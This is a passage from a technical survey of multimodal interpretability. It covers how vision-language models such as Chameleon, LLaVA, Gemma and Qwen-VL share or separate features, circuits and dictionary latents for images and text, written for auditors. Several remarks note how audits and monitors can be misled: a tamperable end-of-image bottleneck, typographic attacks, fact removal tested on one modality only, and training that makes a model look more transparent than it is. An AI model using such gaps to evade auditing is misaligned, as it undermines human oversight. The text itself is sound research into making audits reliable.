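One design uses a single encoder for images and text. *CLIPPO* (2022) renders captions as images and feeds them to the same encoder as the photographs, so it needs no text encoder. Other CLIP variants of that period kept ordinary text tokens but sent them through the same transformer as the image patches. Contrastive training makes the outputs for a photograph and its caption similar. But such an encoder can easily distinguish text from photographs, and the loss does not require its inner layers to represent a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" similarly.

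Today it is more common to use a single transformer for both visual and text tokens, as in Chameleon or the language model inside LLaVA. Training usually rewards only correct next-token predictions, so the objective doesn't directly push the representations of an image and its caption together.

Inputs from two modalities can pass through the same weights and still activate different neurons. Suppose a feed-forward layer has two ReLU neurons, one that takes the first coordinate of the residual stream and one that takes the second. If a photograph of a dog is represented as $(1, 0)$ and the word "dog" as $(0, 1)$, the photograph activates only the first neuron and the word only the second. An auditor who had labelled the second neuron "dog" and used it to detect dogs would miss the photograph.

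In the strict sense, weight tying means that a language model uses the same matrix to turn each input word into a vector and to turn the final activation into a score for every word. Each word therefore has the same vector at input and output. Tying does not constrain how the model represents images, because visual tokens come from an image encoder and bypass this matrix at the input. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 tie their input and output matrices, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B keep them separate.

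### How tying affects reading activations as words

Tying matters to auditors because they use the output matrix to translate intermediate activations into words. The logit lens applies the matrix $W_U$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ as if it were the last layer. The tuned lens first corrects for differences between layers with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a shift $\mathbf{b}_\ell$:

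$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\,W_U, \qquad \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell\mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

Tying made the early layers of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, harder to read, even though the activations start out in the same vocabulary that the lens uses. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares tied and untied versions of the model. At the input layer, the tuned lens's predictions differed from the model's final predictions by about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The difference narrowed in later layers.

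The reason seems to be that training shapes the tied matrix more for output than for input. After fitting the best linear map between matrices, Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.719 between the tied matrix and the untied model's output matrix, but only 0.525 with its input matrix, although the two OLMo versions also trained on different versions of their dataset. Early in training, the shared matrix receives much larger gradients from the output layer. Scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias, which supports this explanation.

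When the logit lens returns nonsense at an early layer of a tied model, the layer may still contain something of interest. The lens also tends to return the input word at these layers, because it compares the word's vector with the matrix the vector came from. This can mislead an auditor, since the input word is not evidence of what the model is about to do.

### Training on both modalities from the start

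Shared weights do not seem to guarantee shared features, even in models trained on images and text together from the beginning, where the effect should be strongest. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, with several built on existing language models. In Chameleon, the activations for images and text stayed nearly at right angles in every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10. In Emu3, the similarity started at about 0.2 and fell to zero. In LLaVA-OneVision, which builds on an existing language model, it rose with depth to 0.5, and the other models of this type showed the same trend.

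When the researchers clustered the activations, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one modality. The models may still share features across modalities, because a constant offset can separate images from text even when the directions for individual concepts match, as in CLIP.

How information passes from the image to the text is better evidence of separation. A special token marks the end of each image. Serra and colleagues prevented the text that follows from attending either to this token or to the image. The table gives scores for answering questions (VQAv2) and writing captions (COCO).

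| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon 7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most of the image information that reaches the text passes through one token. Emu3 relies less on this token and more on the image itself when it answers questions. Replacing the token's activation with one from a picture of another animal made that animal the more likely answer about 90% of the time in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. This bottleneck is a convenient place for an auditor to inspect, but an attacker could also tamper with it.

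Serra and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck in Chameleon and Emu3 may come from a combination of joint training, generating images as well as text, and using image codes that capture local detail rather than meaning. They did not vary these factors separately. Fine-tuning with the end-of-image token masked spread the information over other tokens, so the architecture does not make the bottleneck inevitable.

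### Whether shared layers rework the image

In models with an image encoder, the shared layers could transform visual tokens much as they transform words, or leave them mostly unchanged for text tokens to draw information from. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue for the second view in *Process then Retrieve*, based on experiments with Google's PaliGemma 3B. They copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The model's output barely changed when they did this to the visual tokens, with an average divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the text tokens.

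The comparison exaggerates the difference. The text tokens include the position where the model produces its answer, so overwriting them late in the network is bound to be destructive. If the text tokens have already received the relevant image information by layer 15, later changes to the visual tokens will have little effect, whether or not earlier layers transformed them. Noise in the late layers of Gemma 4 12B was harmless, apparently for the same reason.

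*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) shows that shared layers can change visual tokens in useful ways. When the question came before the image in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, a linear probe on an object's visual tokens could detect whether the question was about that object. The probe's accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle or late ones, but stayed at chance when the text before the image contained no question. Adding or subtracting the corresponding direction changed the models' answers to about 60% of counting questions and nearly all questions of two other types.

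A visual feature can therefore depend on the words around the picture. An auditor who measures it with a neutral prompt may get a different value from the one it has when the model is in use, so tests should include realistic prompts, in the order users or developers will supply them.

### Experts and weights for a single modality

In some models, training determines how much of the network the modalities share. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Auditors can count how many tokens from each modality go to each expert.

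*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of each expert's tokens that came from text in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, using equal numbers of image patches and text tokens. The experts fell into two groups, although nothing in training required them to specialise. The largest cluster on the image side, 462 experts, received 0–5% of their tokens from text. The largest on the text side, 433 experts, received 60–65% from text. Gemma 4 26B-A4B showed a similar division, but Kimi-VL did not clearly split into two groups.

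The two clusters are specialised to very different degrees. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) scores an expert that receives a share $p$ of its tokens from text as

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

so that 1 means a single modality and 0 an even mix. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the image experts in Qwen3-VL would score 0.83 and the text experts 0.05. The model has experts that hardly ever process text, but the typical "text" expert also handles plenty of image patches.

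In the models trained for that work, specialisation was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) describes the same pattern. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) instead reports mostly text experts in the early layers, with more image and mixed experts later. The middle layers look like the best place to search for shared features, but the last layers may differ between models.

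Developers also have a practical reason to separate the modalities. When *Beyond Language Modeling* replaced a shared feed-forward layer with one for images and one for text, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, fell from 15.93 to 15.13. Learned routing lowered it further than fixed divisions of the weights did, to 12.49, though that model also had many more total parameters. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* likewise found that free routing outperformed experts reserved for one modality. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) reports that Aria's experts also came to specialize by modality without being assigned to one.

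An image expert and a text expert can share features because all experts add their output to the same residual stream. Both could write along one "dog" direction, for example. Marsili and colleagues offer some evidence that routing, at least, uses meanings common to images and text. They multiplied the router's vector for each expert by the model's output matrix and listed the ten highest-scoring words. In layer 18, these lists identified 23 medical, 44 mathematical and 34 satellite-imaging experts without any test data. Images from each field activated the matching group most. An auditor could use the word lists alone to find which experts process medical images.

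### Facts that the model recalls by two routes

Language models store many facts in their feed-forward neurons, but the neurons that matter for a fact about a person can differ depending on whether the prompt gives a name or a photograph, which an auditor might not expect. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron made the answer word more likely. In InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, the 1,000 most important neurons for a fact overlapped by only 0.022 between text and image prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a prompt gave both the name and the picture, the important neurons were almost the same as for the picture alone. Qwen-VL, from the same year, had a higher overlap between text and image prompts, at around 0.3.

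The separation affects attempts to change what a model knows. Fu and colleagues edited facts using prompts with images, then asked about them with and without the image. After edits with FiNE, a method that changes selected neurons, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 86.5% of questions with an image but only 68.3% of text-only questions. The figures were 92.3% and 79.8% for Qwen-VL, and 97.0% and 92.7% for LLaVA. A developer who tried to remove a dangerous fact and tested only one kind of prompt could easily overestimate how well the removal worked.

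Ordinary fine-tuning changed the answer in both modalities at least 98% of the time, so one update can affect both routes. But it also badly disrupted the models' answers to unrelated questions. Editing the text neurons and image neurons in separate steps changed the answer in both modalities more than 91% of the time in all three models, and it disrupted unrelated answers less than fine-tuning did.

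### Five tasks in two forms

Neuron lists for single facts leave open how much of a whole computation the modalities share. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the circuits for five tasks, each in a text version and an image version:

- Counting: how many of seven listed or pictured objects are, say, trees?
- Arithmetic: what is the result of a sum or product, given as text or as a picture of the same characters?
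- Ordering: what colour is the third of four objects from the left?
- Factual recall: which sport does this athlete play, or which country is this landmark in?
- Sentiment: is the scene in this description or picture happy, sad or neutral?

The models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. All three combine an image encoder with a language model, and the circuits lie in the language model. Gemma 3's language model had images in its original training data, while Qwen2-VL's started from a model trained only on text. The table gives accuracy on text, then on images.

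| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

A circuit here is a set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons, each at a particular token position. To find one, the researchers paired every prompt with another that has a different answer, such as a list with three trees instead of two. They asked how far the model's preference for "2" over "3" would move if one component $u$ behaved as it does on the other prompt. Testing every component separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

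$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}_i}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

$a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations on the two prompts. $\mathrm{LD}$, the logit difference, is the right answer's score minus the score of the other prompt's answer. The gradient is averaged over five inputs on the line between the two prompts.

The components with the largest effects form a candidate circuit. To check it on new prompts, the researchers gave every component outside the circuit its activation from the other prompt and computed the circuit's faithfulness:

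$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

$\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the intact model, and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}$ is the logit difference with all components replaced. If these are 4 and −4, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 has a faithfulness of $6.4/8$, or 80%. Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80% for each task, model and modality. The text circuits contained 1% to 20% of all components, and the image circuits contained 3% to 20%.

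### How much the circuits overlap

The researchers divided each prompt into the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the query, and the last position, where the model produces its answer. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, adjusted for chance. Two circuits of 100 components each, with 20 in common, have a raw overlap of $20/180$, or 0.11. If random circuits of that size overlap by 0.03, the adjusted figure is $(0.11-0.03)/(1-0.03)$, or about 0.08.

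On average, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position. Little overlap is understandable at the data positions, since those tokens come from different sources. But the query uses the same words in both versions, and mostly different components still process "How many trees are there?" depending on whether it follows a list or a picture.

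These percentages probably understate the sharing. The adjustment treats 100% as the best possible score, but even two searches for the same text circuit would probably not agree perfectly if they used different prompts. When several components can do the same job, small differences in their estimated effects determine which ones enter the circuit.

Nikankin and colleagues tested for this kind of equivalence by swapping parts between circuits. They replaced the query components in a task's image circuit with those from its text circuit, then measured faithfulness on image prompts. They also did the reverse on text prompts, and repeated the test for the data and answer parts. A swap counted as successful if faithfulness stayed near the original circuit's level, and as a failure if it fell to the level of randomly chosen components.

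Swapping the query parts or the answer parts made little difference, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the random level in every task. The models therefore process pictures and text descriptions with components that do different work. The components that then process the question and produce the answer are also mostly different for the two formats, but they can replace one another.

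Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much more sharing in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* They compared Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which takes only text, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Of the 6,312 neurons that mattered for solving problems in either model, 74.5% mattered in both. But this compares two models from the same family rather than two modalities in one model, and the inputs to both included a written solution. The overlap may mostly reflect how the models process that text, which would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the query and answer parts are interchangeable. Disabling the shared neurons reduced accuracy on visual mathematics problems to zero, but so complete a collapse suggests the models could no longer produce usable answers of any kind.

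### Moving image activations to an earlier layer

The difference in the data parts may explain the lower accuracy on images. Nikankin and colleagues compared each visual token with the tokens of the matching text and found that they became more similar in later layers, a trend also reported in work with sparse autoencoders. By those layers, most of the image information that would reach later positions had already reached them.

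The researchers tried to correct this with back-patching, which needs no training:

1. Run the model on the image prompt and save the activations of the visual tokens at a late layer.
2. Run it again, but insert the saved activations at an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, so that the question can draw on the more text-like version of the image.

For counting in Qwen2-VL, back-patching worked best when it moved activations from around layer 20 to around layer 15. Across all tasks and models, it raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, while factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points in the three models. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs from VQAv2, the models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

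Back-patching also gives the image extra processing, which could help by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, whose tokens need no alignment, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. Factual recall was again an exception in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, where the control usually did better. The reported gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layers found in a search over many combinations. Still, the results support the view that late alignment causes part of the accuracy gap, and that image features become easier for the rest of the model to use as they come to resemble text.

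### What an auditor can carry over

Suppose an auditor has found the circuit a model uses to identify a landmark's country from the landmark's name, and has verified it on text. That circuit may explain little about how the model identifies the country from a photograph. The model probably uses different components to process the picture than to process the name, so the auditor has to find those components using images.

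The query and answer parts are more likely to carry over. However, the swapping test shows only that the text components are sufficient when they replace the image components, not that the model needs them when it processes a photograph. If the auditor disables the text components to remove an ability, the remaining image components may preserve it.

The auditor should therefore run two tests on image prompts. Keeping the text circuit and replacing everything else shows whether that circuit can produce the answer alone. Removing only the text circuit shows whether the model depends on it. A monitor placed at the answer position has the best chance of working for both modalities, because the circuits overlap most there, but it also needs testing on images. The evidence comes from open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that gave one-word answers about single images, so larger models and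 longer answers could show more sharing or less.

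## Reading image tokens with dictionaries trained on text

In generative vision-language models, image activations become more like text activations in later layers. An auditor might therefore hope to inspect images with sparse autoencoders already trained on the language model's text. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public set of such dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia has descriptions of their latents. Building a set that also covers images would take a lot of computation and relabelling. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate that Gemma Scope took about 20% as much computation as GPT-3. Relabelling the latents for the 2B model alone would take about half a million requests to a language model.

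The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on photographs of the bridge even though its dictionary was trained only on text, which suggests that dictionaries trained on text can also work on image tokens. Systematic tests have had more mixed results.

### From image patch to residual stream

In the simplest generative models, the projector between the image encoder and the language model is a single linear layer. CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, and the projector turns the vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ for each patch into a visual token:

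$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(0)} = W\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Nothing in the training loss requires this token to resemble the vector of any word.

A text dictionary for layer 5 is trained only on text activations from that layer. If an auditor applies it to a visual token, it returns a list of active latents even when the token is unlike anything in its training data, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether the list means anything.

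### The layer at which images begin to fit

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, joined CLIP to Gemma 2 2B with a linear projector and trained only the projector. The language model stayed exactly as it was, so its Gemma Scope dictionaries still described it. They then applied three measures at each layer $\ell$. The first is the reconstruction error, averaged over the $N$ visual tokens:

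$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)})\right\rVert_2^2$$

The second is the average fraction of the dictionary's latents active on a visual token. Text activates few latents, so a much higher fraction for images suggests the dictionary fits them poorly. For the third, the researchers took the three most active latents across all of an image's tokens and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of them strongly matched something in the picture. They first removed latents that fire on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data, since these give little information about any one picture.

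For comparison, the information in each image was also written out as text and run through the same model. Before about layer 18 of 26, the dictionaries reconstructed visual tokens badly and used too many latents, which rarely described the picture. All three measures converged at around that layer.

The third measure is lenient, because one good description out of three is enough, wherever in the image the latent fired. The first measure depends on vector length. If a dictionary's reconstruction is off by 10% of a vector's length, the squared error is 1 for a vector of length 10 and 100 for a vector of length 100. Visual token vectors can be much longer than text token vectors, and long vectors may also push more latents past their thresholds. Vector length could therefore explain some of the early misfit.

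Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements with other models, using the image encoder DINOv2 as well as CLIP. They found the same late alignment in Gemma 2 2B and 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the visual tokens did not fit the text dictionaries at any depth. They conclude that late alignment is not a general property of language models.

Llama's projector may have learned a poor mapping, so the architecture may not be the reason. With DINOv2 and an ordinary projector, the Llama model correctly answered 41.0% of the questions on GQA, a test about photographs, while the much smaller Gemma 2 2B answered 43.5%.

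### Reading visual tokens as words

A dictionary is not the only way to read a visual token. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three methods that need no training. One finds the words whose input vectors are most similar to the token. Another is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix. Their own method, LatentLens, compares the token with words in context:

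1. Run about three million image captions through the language model as text.
2. Store the activations of their words at eight different layers.
3. Find the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to the visual token, from any layer, and return the words and captions they came from.

For a patch showing a clock on a tower, the result might be the word "clocks" in a caption about a tower with gold clocks. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch. On average across 15 models and all layers tested, LatentLens gave a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% for input vectors and 24% for the logit lens.

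The judge agreed fairly well with people (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68), but it also accepted words that named abstract associations or things elsewhere in the picture. The result also varies a lot between finished models: 86% for Molmo 7B, 55% to 62% for LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B, and 33% to 35% for LLaVA-NeXT 34B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B.

The logit lens can especially mislead an auditor about text in images. On a patch that contained the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word. An auditor checking for typographic attacks would want the word in the image.

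LatentLens also offers an explanation for late alignment. Visual tokens at the input were usually most similar to text activations from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, and they changed little from layer to layer. If Gemma 2 behaves the same way, its text activations change with depth until they resemble the visual tokens, rather than the reverse, and the dictionary trained on text at that depth is the first to fit. An auditor could test this by applying a middle-layer dictionary to visual tokens at the input, after rescaling them to the length of text activations.

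LatentLens also weakens the case that Llama's visual tokens are unreadable. It found fitting words for most visual tokens at every layer of three models built on Llama 3 8B. These models had a larger projector than the one Kravets and colleagues used.

### What the tokens contain at the input

A study from March 2026 reaches a similar conclusion by other means. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, sorted the visual tokens entering LLaVA 1.5 7B into three groups:

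- Sink tokens are nearly identical for every image. Some of them later attract a lot of attention, but they carry no information about the particular picture.
- Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, are also much the same from image to image and attract little attention.
- Alive tokens, about 60%, carry the content.

Deleting the dead tokens raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. If Gemma's tokens divide in the same way, about 40% of any average over all its visual tokens, including the reconstruction error, has nothing to do with what the picture shows.

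To find out what one token can hold, Fan and colleagues drew objects and short words small enough to fit in a single patch. The model recognised six of the objects and also gave the right colour and number for five of them. A token can therefore carry several facts at once, though it is hard to tell how often tokens do from so few drawings.

They also retrained the model so that visual tokens skipped the first few layers. The version in which they entered at layer 5 had an average score of 53.3, slightly better than the original, which is consistent with visual tokens already resembling middle-layer text. Later processing matters more for some tasks. The researchers trained another version in which visual tokens could not exchange information with one another inside the language model. Its score for general questions stayed at 58.7, but its score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2.

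Comparing image tokens with the input vectors for single words reveals little of their content. Only about 2% of tokens on a labelled object had the object's name among their five most similar input vectors, though this share rose to about 10% after layer 7. An auditor who used this method alone would conclude that the model barely represented most of the objects in the images.

### Readable after the model has stopped looking

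If visual tokens don't fit the text dictionary until layer 18, the model may already have extracted the information it uses from them. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Line of Sight* with LLaVA-NeXT 7B, whose language model did train on images. They set all visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in the early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. This is weak evidence because a coherent description can still be wrong, but steering the visual tokens also had less effect in deeper layers.

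The researchers then compared steering directions from images with directions from text. To steer a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", they subtracted the mean activation for hay images from the mean for pizza images and added the result to every visual token. The model then described a picnic. They also built directions from the class names in two ways, using the output matrix and using the model's activations on the names as text. Neither worked better than a random direction.

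So in this model, text directions failed at the layers where visual tokens still affected the answer. This suggests that text features appear in the visual tokens mainly after the model has stopped using them. Even an accurately described text latent at a late layer may therefore, like the late probes in Gemma 4 12B, pick up information that no longer affects the answer. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, as they did not study whether the information they read from the tokens affects behaviour.

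### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues propose to make images fit from the start. Their method, VISTA, keeps the image encoder, the language model and the text dictionaries frozen and adds a term to the loss that trains the projector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} \left\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}) - \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\right\rVert_2^2$$

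The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises visual tokens that the text dictionaries cannot reconstruct, over a set of layers $M$ (in practice, the first five). With this loss, visual tokens fitted the dictionaries from the first layer in all the language models, including Llama. For DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, the share of images with a matching description roughly tripled on average across layers. The share was about as high on 500 images from a collection that includes styles other than photographs.

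How much VISTA hurts performance depends on the model. The table gives accuracy on GQA and the F1 score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image. Each cell gives the result with ordinary training, then with VISTA.

| Language model | Image encoder | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0 / 41.0 | 80.2 / 75.1 |
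| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 / 47.3 | 83.0 / 82.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6 / 44.2 | 82.5 / 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 / 51.6 | 78.5 / 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3 / 44.5 | 76.5 / 79.6 |

Llama improved, perhaps because the extra term gave its projector guidance it had lacked. Gemma with CLIP worsened the most. Extending the penalty to every layer was also slightly counterproductive, because it lowered the rate of matching descriptions in the last layers.

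Training minimised reconstruction error directly, so a low error is no longer evidence here, and steering is a better test. On 100 photographs, the researchers selected the tokens that covered one object. They subtracted the text direction for that object, or added the direction for another, and asked the model to describe the picture. A description scored 2 if the object had gone or changed and the rest was accurate, 1 if the edit worked but the model invented other details, and 0 if it failed. The table gives average scores with Gemma 2 2B, alongside two methods that steer CLIP with dictionaries trained on images.

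| Method | Image encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Ordinary projector | I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary projector | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Image dictionary, whole image | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Image dictionary, patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

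The low scores for ordinary projectors match Rajaram and colleagues' findings. With DINOv2, VISTA produces much higher scores, and a text direction can be used to remove an object from the model's representation of an image. But about half of these removals left invented details in the model's descriptions. In one case, removing a cat from a couch led the model to describe a person in a white shirt sitting there.

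With CLIP, the extra training did not help, probably because information about an object is often not in the tokens at the object's location. The token on which an object's text latent fired most strongly lay on that object 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA and 20.1% with CLIP. The figure for CLIP rose to 64.2% with Gemma 2 9B. An auditor of a CLIP-based model therefore can't assume that a patch contains a knife just because a "knife" latent fires on it.

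### Whether a model trained to look readable is a fair object of audit

If a developer ships a model with a VISTA projector, auditing its readable tokens is auditing the product itself. But an auditor who retrains the projector of someone else's finished model in order to read it creates a different model, and findings about its visual tokens may not apply to the original. The Llama model with DINOv2, for example, gained more than ten points on GQA, so it must have answered at least a tenth of the questions differently.

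Even for the developer's own model, the new term can make an audit misleading. It penalises whatever the text dictionary cannot express, such as a texture or a face for which it has no latent. Training can discard that information, which makes the model worse but leaves the audit accurate. Because the first term of the loss still rewards correct answers, training can also keep the information in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The model then looks more transparent than it is. The steering results show that the text latents affect the model's descriptions, but they don't rule out effects from the rest of the activation.

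An auditor could check whether the dictionary misses anything important by training linear probes on only the part of the image tokens that it fails to reconstruct. If a probe can identify weapons or faces from that part, the dictionary is missing information that the model may use. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare visual concepts may activate only broader, less precise text latents.

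*SAVERA* (2026) goes further in this direction by giving images and text a shared sparse encoder but separate decoders, and by training each image's codes to match those of its caption. Separate decoders allow a concept to have a different direction in each modality, which a dictionary trained only on text does not. But training again rewards the match between the codes, so the match needs the same kind of independent check.

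### Dictionaries trained on images and text together

The alternative is to train a new dictionary on both image and text tokens inside the language model. Rajaram and colleagues did this at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, using 1.2 million captioned images. Replacing the image tokens with their reconstructions lowered benchmark accuracy only slightly. Replacing all tokens reduced it nearly to chance, probably because the dictionaries were trained mostly on captions, while the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions.

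The latents affected the model's output. When the researchers switched on a water-related latent across a picture of a cannon on dry land, the model described a moat. People who looked at samples of latents judged that more of them had the same meaning in images and text in deeper layers than in earlier ones. But they found the latents only slightly easier to interpret than ordinary neurons.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report more sharing in LLaVA 1.5. When they asked the model to define a concept such as "clock" and then to describe a picture of one, many of the same latents were active both times. However, they took the activations for the picture from the model's written response, so the comparison is largely between text and text, and the overlap provides little evidence about the visual tokens themselves.

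In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) scored latents in Qwen2.5-VL 7B separately on images and text. For each latent, they collected images and captions that activate it and masked everything except the active patches or words. They embedded the remainder with SigLIP 2 and computed the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, a weighted average of the similarities between examples. At layer 15, latents that fire for both modalities scored 0.492 on images and 0.869 on text.

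The gap is large, but the two numbers may not be on the same scale. Suppose random pairs of masked captions had an average similarity of 0.80 and random pairs of masked images 0.30. The latents would then score 35% of the way from chance to perfect on text, and 27% on images. Without the real baselines, we can't tell from the scores how much less coherent the latents are on images.

Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to ordinary autoencoders treating each image patch as a separate item, like a word, although an object usually covers many patches. A latent can then fire on patches that merely look alike. One latent that should have marked a hat also fired on the wearer's black suit, and another fired on both a park bench and the grass around it.

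Their remedy first groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another into regions. Let $s_j^g$ be the strength of latent $j$ in region $g$, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the region's patches. With $G$ regions and $F$ latents, two penalties join the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{g} s_j^g\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j} s_j^g$$

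The exclusive penalty discourages a latent from spreading over several regions. Ignoring the constant factor, it is $(1+1)^2 = 4$ for one latent with strength 1 in two regions, but $1+1 = 2$ for two latents with strength 1 in one region each. The group penalty encourages the patches of a region to use the same latents. It is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ if one latent fires at strength 1 on all four patches of a region, but 4 if four latents each fire at strength 1 on one patch. A drawback of the exclusive penalty is that it also penalizes a single "dog" latent when a picture has two dogs in different places.

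At layer 15, the scores of latents that fire for both modalities rose from 0.492 to 0.518 on images and from 0.869 to 0.881 on text. These gains are small and may partly come from selection, because many latents stopped firing for both. The share that fire for both fell from 68.1% to 40.4%, while the share that fire only for images rose from 27.2% to 58.1%. The score of the image-only latents fell from 0.479 to 0.441.

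Another of their measurements matters more to an auditor who wants to use the same latent names for text and images. A language model summarised what each latent responds to in images and in text, then judged whether the summaries agreed. The proportion of latents that a single name could cover is the share that fire for both modalities multiplied by the share of those whose summaries agree.

| Layer | Ordinary: both modalities | Ordinary: both, same meaning | Structured: both modalities | Structured: both, same meaning |
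|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 22.7% | 72.1% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 25.2% | 48.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 21.9% | 40.4% | 14.1% |
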